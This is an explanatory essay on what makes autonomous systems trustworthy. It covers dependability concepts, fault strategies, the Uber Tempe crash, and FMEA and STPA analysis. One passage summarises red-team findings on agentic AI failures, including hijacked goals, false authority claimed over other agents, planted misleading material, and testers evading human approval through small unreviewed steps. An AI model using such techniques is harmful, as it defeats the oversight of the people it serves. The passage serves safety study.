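# Trustworthy machine intelligence and what the study of failures contributes to it

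## What would make an autonomous machine trustworthy?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction at the time. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, inspection drones, and software agents, which use a language model to write code, send email or buy things for someone. Because nobody supervises each step, the people who build, license, use or stand near such a system need some reason to expect it to behave well. Engineers and philosophers have worked on this problem under several names, including dependability, assurance and trustworthy autonomy.

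### Autonomy and learned components

A lift is automated. It goes to the floor whose button someone pressed, and its designers worked out every case beforehand. An autonomous system, unlike a highly automated one, can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. This ability makes the system valuable, but it also makes the system hard to vouch for.

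Official definitions of autonomy differ widely. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online collection of terms from international standards, includes one definition under which an autonomous system only has to work for long periods without human intervention. Under another, it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. A driverless taxi fits the first definition, but its passengers would presumably not want it to fit the second. Engineers mostly mean something close to the first. For instance, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the system can act with little or no human supervision.

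The flexibility usually comes from a learned component, a part whose behaviour results from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Most learned components are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers gradually until the function's outputs fit the examples. To make a camera system recognise cats, an engineer supplies labelled pictures instead of writing a definition of a cat. Dstl observes that these pictures partly express the requirement. In conventional software, an assessor can trace what the customer wanted through the design to a particular piece of code. With a learned component, that tracing largely stops at the training data. Reading the numbers does not reveal what the network will do with a picture unlike those in its training set.

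Any claim about how well such a component works must therefore state the conditions under which it applies. Engineers use the term operating domain for the stated conditions under which a system should work, such as the roads, weather, users and tasks. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American research workshops, that an argument for relying on a system is useful only in its intended context. A spotless record on dry suburban streets is weak evidence that a vehicle will drive safely on icy mountain roads. People most want autonomous systems in open environments, where the context can also change over time, sometimes abruptly.

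### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for things going wrong comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

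Suppose the software in a bedside alarm clock holds the wrong date for the start of summer time. The wrong date is the fault, and it lies dormant all winter. When the clocks go forward, this one does not, so the time it stores is an hour slow. That stored time is the error, though it hasn't yet affected anyone. On Monday the alarm, set for seven, rings at eight, and that is the failure. If the owner had noticed the display on Sunday evening and reset the clock, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure. The chain can continue, because the failure of a part is a fault in any larger arrangement that contains it. For example, the late alarm is a fault in the owner's plan to catch a train.

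An attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. It does harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in, which engineers call a vulnerability.

This scheme is harder to apply to learned components, for two reasons. The definition of failure assumes that someone can say what correct service is, but a component that learned from examples may have no written specification, only what people expected of it. The fault is also hard to find. An engineer can point to the wrong date in the clock and correct it, but when a car's vision system misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the cause might lie in the training pictures, in the numbers learned from them or in somebody's decision to let the car drive at night. The scheme already allows for judgement by defining a fault as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, and identifying the fault in a learned component takes a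 good deal of judgement.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is the willingness of a person or institution to depend on a system, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that trust. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, for example by falling asleep in an unsafe self-driving car or refusing to ride in a safe one.

David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body that advises the US government, gave trustworthiness a working definition. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, counts a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

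1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it dependably do use it correctly.

The third is unusual. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its operator to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however well its sensors and brakes work. Tate also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics raised costs without improving detection. So nobody can measure trustworthiness by testing the machine alone. An aircraft system, for example, might be trustworthy only with a trained crew.

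Before a trustworthy system can be put into use, somebody has to know that it is trustworthy. Tate remarks that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it could bear. Builders of autonomous systems are in a similar position. A system is called assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence needed depends on what is at stake. Dstl ties it partly to exposure, so an airliner type that flies in large numbers for years needs far more assurance than a handful of devices used briefly. Dstl also stresses that assurance is no guarantee, and that assessors should try hard to make the system misbehave. Assessors who find no unfavourable evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

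Different parties also need confidence in different things. A manufacturer wants to know that the liability risk is acceptable, a regulator wants to know that the product complies with the law, and an operator wants to know when the machine can be left to work unsupervised. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Their presence is some evidence that the airline's own people believed the plane was safe. That may matter to a traveller who cannot assess a flight-control system, but as Tate notes, it is irrelevant to a regulator.

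Tate criticizes the common advice that developers should "build in" trust. Developers cannot build trust into a machine the way a tailor builds durability into a garment, because trust is an attitude in other people and differs from one person to the next. The usual remedy, making the machine transparent or able to explain itself, does not solve this, since an explanation that helps an operator decide when to step in will seldom satisfy a licensing authority. According to Tate, designers have no method for producing the right degree of trust in everyone beforehand, so they have to find it by trial and error with customers, users and the public.

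Part of this disagreement is about words. People who talk of building in trust often mean trustworthiness, much of which does have to be built in at the design stage. Tate concedes that later training or a new interface generally cannot repair a bad division of labour between human and machine. Even so, a company that has finished designing and testing must still present its evidence to each body that can refuse approval. It usually does this through an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

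### Dependability, and the official lists

Computer engineers had been working with an idea similar to Tate's for decades. Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Since systems usually fail sometimes but may still be dependable, the newer one is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They define trust as accepted dependence, and the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. They also say that one system trusts another to the extent that it makes no provision for the other's failures. By that measure, someone who sets a second alarm trusts the first one less than someone who relies on it alone.

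Tate's first two conditions are easy to recognise in this account. The third is largely missing, because Avižienis and colleagues treat the details of usability as beyond their scope.

Standards bodies have since produced their own definitions. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Because of the word "verifiable", an excellent system that nobody can check is not trustworthy under this definition, whereas Tate would call it trustworthy but not assured. This case can arise with opaque neural networks, so two experts could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy.

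The standard reference in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is revising version 1.0 and in April 2026 issued a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) breaks trustworthiness into seven characteristics and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. Chance and colleagues compared many such lists and sorted their terms into eight categories.

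| Source | Properties |
|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability; for security, also confidentiality |
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias |
| Chance and colleagues | Functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability, ethical behaviour |

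Each list reflects the worries of the people who wrote it. One older definition of dependability centred on availability. Avižienis and colleagues trace it to the international body for telephony, at a time when availability was the telephone companies' main concern. Fairness and explanation appeared on the lists once software began making decisions about people.

The listed properties can also conflict. In this vocabulary, availability is readiness to deliver correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. For example, a driverless shuttle might halt whenever its detector signals a possible person ahead. If the operator lets a faint signal trigger the brakes, the shuttle will rarely hit anyone, but it will also stop for shadows and plastic bags and leave its passengers stranded. Requiring a strong signal keeps the service on time, but the shuttle will eventually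 fail to stop for someone. A better detector reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose how strong a signal should trigger the brakes.

NIST acknowledges such trade-offs and says that analysis can reveal their extent but not how to resolve them, which depends on the values involved. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, a maxim that is hard to apply when strengthening one characteristic weakens another. The lists contain no thresholds and work best as a reminder of what to ask about.

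### Trusting a machine and relying on it

All of this treats trust as willingness to depend, and many philosophers think that leaves out the most important part. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting people is more than merely relying on them, because it means relying on their good will. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They still rely on their fellow shoppers, but they have stopped trusting them. Mere reliance can lead to disappointment but not betrayal. If Kant had slept in one day, neighbours who used his regular habits as a clock might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same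 point about an alarm clock.

The objection to "trustworthy AI" is that a machine has no good will, so talk of trusting it is a category mistake. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a version by the philosopher Mark Ryan, who argues that the most common definitions of trust require the trusted party to have emotional states or be answerable for its actions, and that AI systems meet neither requirement. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the term conceptual nonsense and warned of ethics washing, the use of moral language as a cover for business as usual.

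Baier's account can be challenged even as an account of trust between people, which weakens any argument that depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples, such as that people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. But many of the rival accounts also require some motive or commitment that machines lack. Those that require none, and treat trust as a judgement that the risk is low, do not distinguish trust from reliance.

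Other replies replace good will with something else. Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), use a contract, which states something the system is supposed to do. On their account, trust is warranted when it results from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. If someone relies on a translation program for menus because it translates menus well, their trust is warranted, though only for menus. Trust based on the program's pleasant voice is unwarranted, even if the translations happen to be good. A related reply appeals to proper function, the job that a thing exists to do. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has malfunctioned, which implies more than a mistaken prediction but less than a betrayal. This account suits a smoke alarm better than a general-purpose language model, whose job changes with every request. A third answer, which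 *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) sets out, is that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

The contract reply seems the most useful to an engineer, because it turns a question about attitudes into one that evidence can answer. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) observes that trustworthiness with respect to an explicit contract closely resembles ordinary dependability, with the contract as the list of requirements. The reply does not show that critics of AI who follow Baier are wrong about the ordinary meaning of "trustworthiness".

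Much of the engineering is the same whether or not "trust" is the right word for people's attitude to a machine, since the word does not affect the failure rate. But the choice does affect what kind of evidence should persuade people. They judge a friend by character, and a fluent, sympathetic chatbot encourages them to judge it the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of trust inappropriate for AI and a risk to users, because it has no assured technical basis. They would allow only the kind that people place in a postal service, which works within rules, management and law. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the broader use of "trust" but also takes seriously the warning against treating the technology as human.

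The dispute also affects who answers for a failure. If a machine cannot betray anyone, a complaint of betrayal has to go to the people who made, sold or approved it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies Baier's distinction to patients, who ordinarily count on a doctor's good will as well as the doctor's skill. A program could match the skill, but a hospital that brings one in has to decide which member of staff still owes the patient good will.

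### Three strategies for coping with faults

Engineers have to build dependable systems out of parts that go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the classic methods by where each one breaks the chain from fault to failure. In their model, a system is in one of four states: working correctly, in error, failed safely or failed unsafely.

Fault avoidance keeps the system from leaving the first state. For the alarm clock, this means the manufacturer checks the table of dates before selling the clock. Fault tolerance lets errors occur but corrects them in time, as when the clock compares itself with a radio time signal every night. The remaining strategy, failure management and resilience, deals with errors that get through. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of managing a failure is a train that stops when something breaks and then goes out of service for repair. Resilience applies when the train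 has crashed and the railway has to recover and revise its signalling.

Engineers of critical systems have traditionally put avoiding failures first, typically aiming for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, so they also need a near-complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby judged that understanding to be infeasible at present for learned components, and they considered proposals for guaranteed-safe AI speculative. They concluded that avoidance cannot be the main strategy. Tate was more optimistic, writing in 2021 that assured, trustworthy systems were "not beyond our abilities". The views differ partly because Tate was mostly concerned with how to organise the evidence, while Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that strong enough evidence exists for the learned part.

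They therefore put most weight on tolerance, which means adding other parts to check the learned component. Suppose a car on a motorway reports a bicycle ahead, but the bicycle is a picture on the back of a lorry. A second component with the rule "no bicycles on motorways" can overrule the report. But the same rule would also overrule a correct sighting of a cyclist who had strayed onto the road. Tolerance needs requirements clear enough for a checker to recognise an error. In a car, it also needs a checker that can perceive the road, which may require another learned component.

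For that reason Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs rather than a single one. At one end, designers do not rely on the learned component to behave well and depend entirely on the guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. At the other end, designers rely fully on the component because it has been carefully trained and examined. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective, using the word more narrowly than Tate does. They favour designs near the first end but accept that designers need both perspectives in practice.

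Failure management and resilience are especially useful for new technologies, where some failures are tolerable and people can learn from them. They matter most for general-purpose AI, because its hazards depend on uses that its developers cannot list in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby do not extend this strategy to systems whose failure would be irreversible or have serious consequences for society. For those systems, they would use the same techniques to detect near misses and give early warning, so that people can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage.

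## How do learning-based systems fail, and how is this worked out in advance?

Every strategy for coping with faults requires some idea of what the faults will do. To build a checker for a learned component, for example, engineers must decide which errors it should catch. They therefore collect failure modes, the recognisable ways in which a system or component fails. A pump can leak, seize or run dry. The failure modes of learned components are less familiar, and in some of them every part appears to be in perfect order.

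### How things go wrong by accident

Training pushes a component towards whatever its developers measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects may learn to tip out its bag and collect the same dirt again. An objective can also be incomplete. If developers reward a delivery robot only for speed, nothing in its training will make it slow down near a toddler. More training doesn't help in either case, because the machine is already doing well by the measure it was given.

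Another common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the inputs it meets in use. A drone that learned to spot crop disease from photographs taken in June may do badly in October. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives an extreme example. Basic Q-learning builds a table of how well each action works in each situation, so it has no entry for a situation that never came up in training. A neural network will still produce an answer, which can be worse because the answer may look no different from a good one.

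A typical classifier can be overconfident because it divides a fixed total of confidence among the labels it knows. If it knows only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a kangaroo appears, it has to divide its confidence among those three and may give nearly all of it to one. A system can also ignore how uncertain its measurements are. Larwood and colleagues point out that such a system will struggle when a doubtful reading contradicts a reliable one. They report that AI systems routinely lack techniques for tracking uncertainty, although such techniques exist.

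Perception can also be unstable, so that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that shows green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. If the reading hovers around 50%, the light flickers. Using two thresholds prevents this, with the light turning green at, say, 55% and going back to red only at 45%. In a neural network, the boundary between two labels is too complicated to adjust by hand like this, and a moving object's label can flicker. Attackers exploit the same sensitivity.

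Finally, parts that each work as specified can cause a failure when combined. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The device and the ferries were both working properly. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events system failures and include the 737 Max crashes as examples. They add that current AI is unreliable enough to cause many ordinary component failures too.

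### The crash in Tempe

Several of these mechanisms were involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the system interpreted its sensor data about the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

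| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, a laser rangefinder) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
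| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough that an attentive driver who braked hard within the next 3.5 seconds could have stopped. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects with its label, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Her label kept changing, so although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known motion. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If the label had held,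 though, the software could still have used her movement to predict that she would cross.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

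The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

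NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, records that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The traditional tool for finding failures in advance is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team splits the system into components, lists the ways each one could fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe its effect is, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to detect before it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores to get a priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

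An FMEA of the Uber car might have included the rows below. The scores are invented to show the method.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Stops sending data | System alerts the operator and hands back control | 7 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Object classifier | Label keeps changing | Path prediction restarts each time, and the car may not brake | 10 | 6 | 8 | 480 |
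| Operator | Looks away from the road | Nobody takes over in an emergency | 10 | 6 | 7 | 420 |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is very good at producing entries like the first row, because it makes a team consider every sensor and cable, including the routine ones. The second row would have been very useful, but to fill in the effect, whoever examined the classifier would have needed to know that a different piece of software discarded an object's history.

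An analysis that asks what happens if each component fails would probably have missed the one-second delay in braking, because that night the brake controller did what its designers had specified. The Volvo's emergency braking did not fail either, since Uber had arranged for it to be off. Leveson and Thomas attribute this kind of omission to the method's assumption that a team can study components separately and then combine the results.

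A team that ranks failures only by the product of their scores could give a rare death the same priority as a frequent irritation. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others has a product of 40, as does a nuisance with scores of 2, 5 and 4. The likelihood score also suits some parts better than others. A manufacturer can estimate a brake hose's failure rate from past hoses, but a classifier's rate depends on where the car goes and whom it meets. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way such estimates require.

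### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like these. She has complained that the usual tools are 40 to 65 years old and assume that component failures cause accidents. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for ways a controller could issue a harmful command, or omit a necessary one, even if nothing is broken.

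The analysis has four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's definition of a hazard, which is roughly a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the Uber car, the loss is a death and the hazard is the car approaching a person without enough room to stop.

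Second, the team draws the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Uber's managers supervised the operator, who supervised the driving system, which controlled the brakes. Third, the team takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four ways:

1. A controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. It gives an unsafe command.
3. It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
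4. It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

In the fourth step the team looks for causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, distinguishes faults in a controller's process model (its internal picture of what it controls) from faults in its control algorithm (the rules by which it decides). Thomas (2024) illustrates the first kind with a spacecraft lander. Vibration from its unfolding legs produces a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model shows the craft on the ground while it is still in the air. The computer shuts off the thrusters and the lander crashes. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in much the same way, and say its engines stopped 40 metres up. The vibration was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it.

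For Tempe, the last two steps might give the following.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Does not brake for a person crossing | Process model shows a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane |
| Driving system | Slows too late and too gently | Control algorithm delays hard braking, then forbids it if a crash is unavoidable |
| Operator | Takes over too late | Eyes on a phone, and no alert when the emergency begins |
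| Uber's managers | Do not correct operators who look away | They rarely review the video, and they have removed the second operator |

The second row is the one FMEA would probably miss. The table also shows how choices that each had a reason behind them were unsafe in combination. Delaying the brakes prevented needless emergency stops, and seemed tolerable because an operator was watching. Cutting the crew from two operators to one seemed tolerable because a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking easier. The Volvo's own braking system was also off, which left one bored person as the last safeguard.

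Such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident than before one. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team cannot use it to estimate how often labels will flicker. An analyst can write "wrong label" as a cause but cannot deduce which pedestrians will be mislabeled, or in what light. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of automated driving, points out that the team has to supply the hazards at the start. It also mentions a criticism that STPA gives its users too little guidance.

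Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. These are strong claims from advocates of the method, but *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* offers some outside support. In it, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues tried eight methods of accident investigation on the Tempe crash. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST, which uses the same theory of accidents as STPA, covered every level from equipment to government policy. Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, but they admit it had an advantage because some of their criteria came from the researcher who devised it. FMEA was not among the eight, and explaining a known crash is a different task from predicting one. Still, if a team working on a car like Uber's has time for only STPA or FMEA, STPA is probably the better choice, because so much of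 the trouble lay in decisions about who would brake and when.

### Catalogues of failure modes

Both methods depend on what participants can imagine, so it helps to start from a list of failures elsewhere. Microsoft published one of the first such lists from industry in 2019. It separated intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones, such as those due to distribution shift or a badly chosen reward.

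In April 2025 Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, produced a taxonomy of failures in software agents. The team began with failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, asked other groups in the company to check the categories, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy divides failures into security failures, such as an outsider altering what the agent is trying to do, and safety failures, such as giving some users worse service than others. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, such as hallucination, that matter more when a model can act.

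The list needed revision within about a year. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories after twelve months of testing deployed agents. They are:

- compromised plug-ins and other third-party parts
- hijacked goals
- agents that claim false authority over other agents
- deceptive images shown to agents that operate a screen
- misleading material planted early in a session
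- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's internal design

Some of these had hardly been possible before. Agents that operate a screen, for instance, had moved from research into products in the meantime.

All seven are security failures. This may reflect the method as much as the agents, since a team that spends a year attacking systems will mostly find ways to attack them. Accidents in ordinary use would presumably show up better in incident reports. The earlier list also held up rather well, since it already included getting around human approval, the weakness that the testers exploited most consistently. Sometimes they did this through a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review, although the combined result did.

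### Failures between people and machines

In December 2025, Larwood and colleagues published a method for analysing failures at the points where a person and an autonomous system exchange information. Its five steps are to draw the activities of both sides, mark each point of contact, apply a general list of failure modes to it, adapt these to the application, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects. At each point, analysts ask, for example, whether the machine's output is accurate and stable and whether its stated uncertainty is correct. They also ask whether the person is using the output as the designer intended.

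The worked example is an imaginary air traffic controller who has to fit an unplanned landing into a busy schedule, with an AI system recommending where to put it. One failure mode is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. The analysis traces this failure forward to its effects, where the controller either learns to ignore the system or follows it without understanding, and back to its possible causes, which may be unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing. The audible alert in Tempe, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, would count as this kind of failure because no one could have used it. The method is sensible but largely untried, and Larwood and colleagues do not report a comparison with older methods.

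### The objection that every list is incomplete

Larwood and colleagues say that their method is not exhaustive, and Microsoft calls its taxonomy a living document. A list of known failures is worth little as proof of safety, because checking every item does not rule out an accident that isn't on the list. However, statisticians can sometimes estimate how much remains undiscovered.

A list of general types can come closer to completeness than a list of particular cases. Once a team has written down a command, STPA's four types cover most of the ways it could be unsafe. The remaining gaps are mainly in what the team left off the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby blame many system failures on drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition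 in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting of both.

In Tempe, though, Uber knew about jaywalkers but had not made its software account for them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

### What a known failure mode is good for

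Listing a failure mode protects people only once someone acts on it. Uber's conduct before and after the crash illustrates the six main ways of acting on one.

1. It can set a requirement. Uber's revised software had to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might do.
2. It can change the design. The new software kept an object's history when the label changed, and it braked hard even if this would only soften a collision. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's own braking could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber had made several of the changes with that crash in mind, so it says less about the next unusual pedestrian.
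3. It can narrow the operating domain. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where it had previously allowed 45.
4. It can tell a runtime monitor, a separate part that checks behaviour during operation, what to watch for. Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
5. It can challenge an assurance case. Uber relied on the claim that an attentive operator would take over in time. In the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, which was a good reason to doubt that claim. But Uber had no formal safety plan, and so no obvious place to record the doubt.
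6. It can inform users. Uber's new training covered the limits of both the Volvo's system and its own. This is usually the weakest remedy. The operator in Tempe had also learned about the system's limits, and she had driven the route 73 times.

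## How much can testing show?

Uber's self-driving cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of them killed someone on it. Each uneventful trip was some evidence that the cars were safe. Statisticians can calculate how strong such evidence is, and for rare failures it is usually disappointingly weak.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a trip, a mile or an hour, and suppose the trials are independent of one another. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants confidence c that the failure rate is no worse than p needs enough trials that a system with that rate would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, such a system should have only a 5% chance of a clean record. In general,

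(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n = −ln(1 − c) / p

For 95% confidence, the numerator of this fraction is very close to 3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is no worse than one in a million. Uber's 50,000 trips could show, at best, that fewer than one trip in 17,000 ends in a death. For an average American driver, about one five-mile trip in 18 million does.

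The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013, American road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. With p set to that rate and c to 95%, the formula requires 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

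That is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder questions and for two more common kinds of failure.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
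| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of an estimated rate depends on how many failures the tester has seen, and estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. Estimating the death rate that precisely would take a test in which about 96 people die. The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the test would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

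Injury and crash rates are easier to measure than death rates, since a few million miles can be enough and a fleet can cover that distance in months. But a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could be good at avoiding minor collisions in car parks and bad at seeing pedestrians at night. Robotaxi companies can now drive roughly the mileage needed to measure death rates, but they do so while carrying passengers, after somebody has decided to allow the cars on the road.

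The 95% in these figures means that a fleet with a worse rate than the human one would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the cars are 95% likely to be safe.

### A billion hours

The usual target for civil airliners is stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

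By the failure-free formula, 95% confidence in that target takes 3 billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure by another route. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a one-in-eleven chance of running for another 10,000. To show an even chance of another billion hours, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

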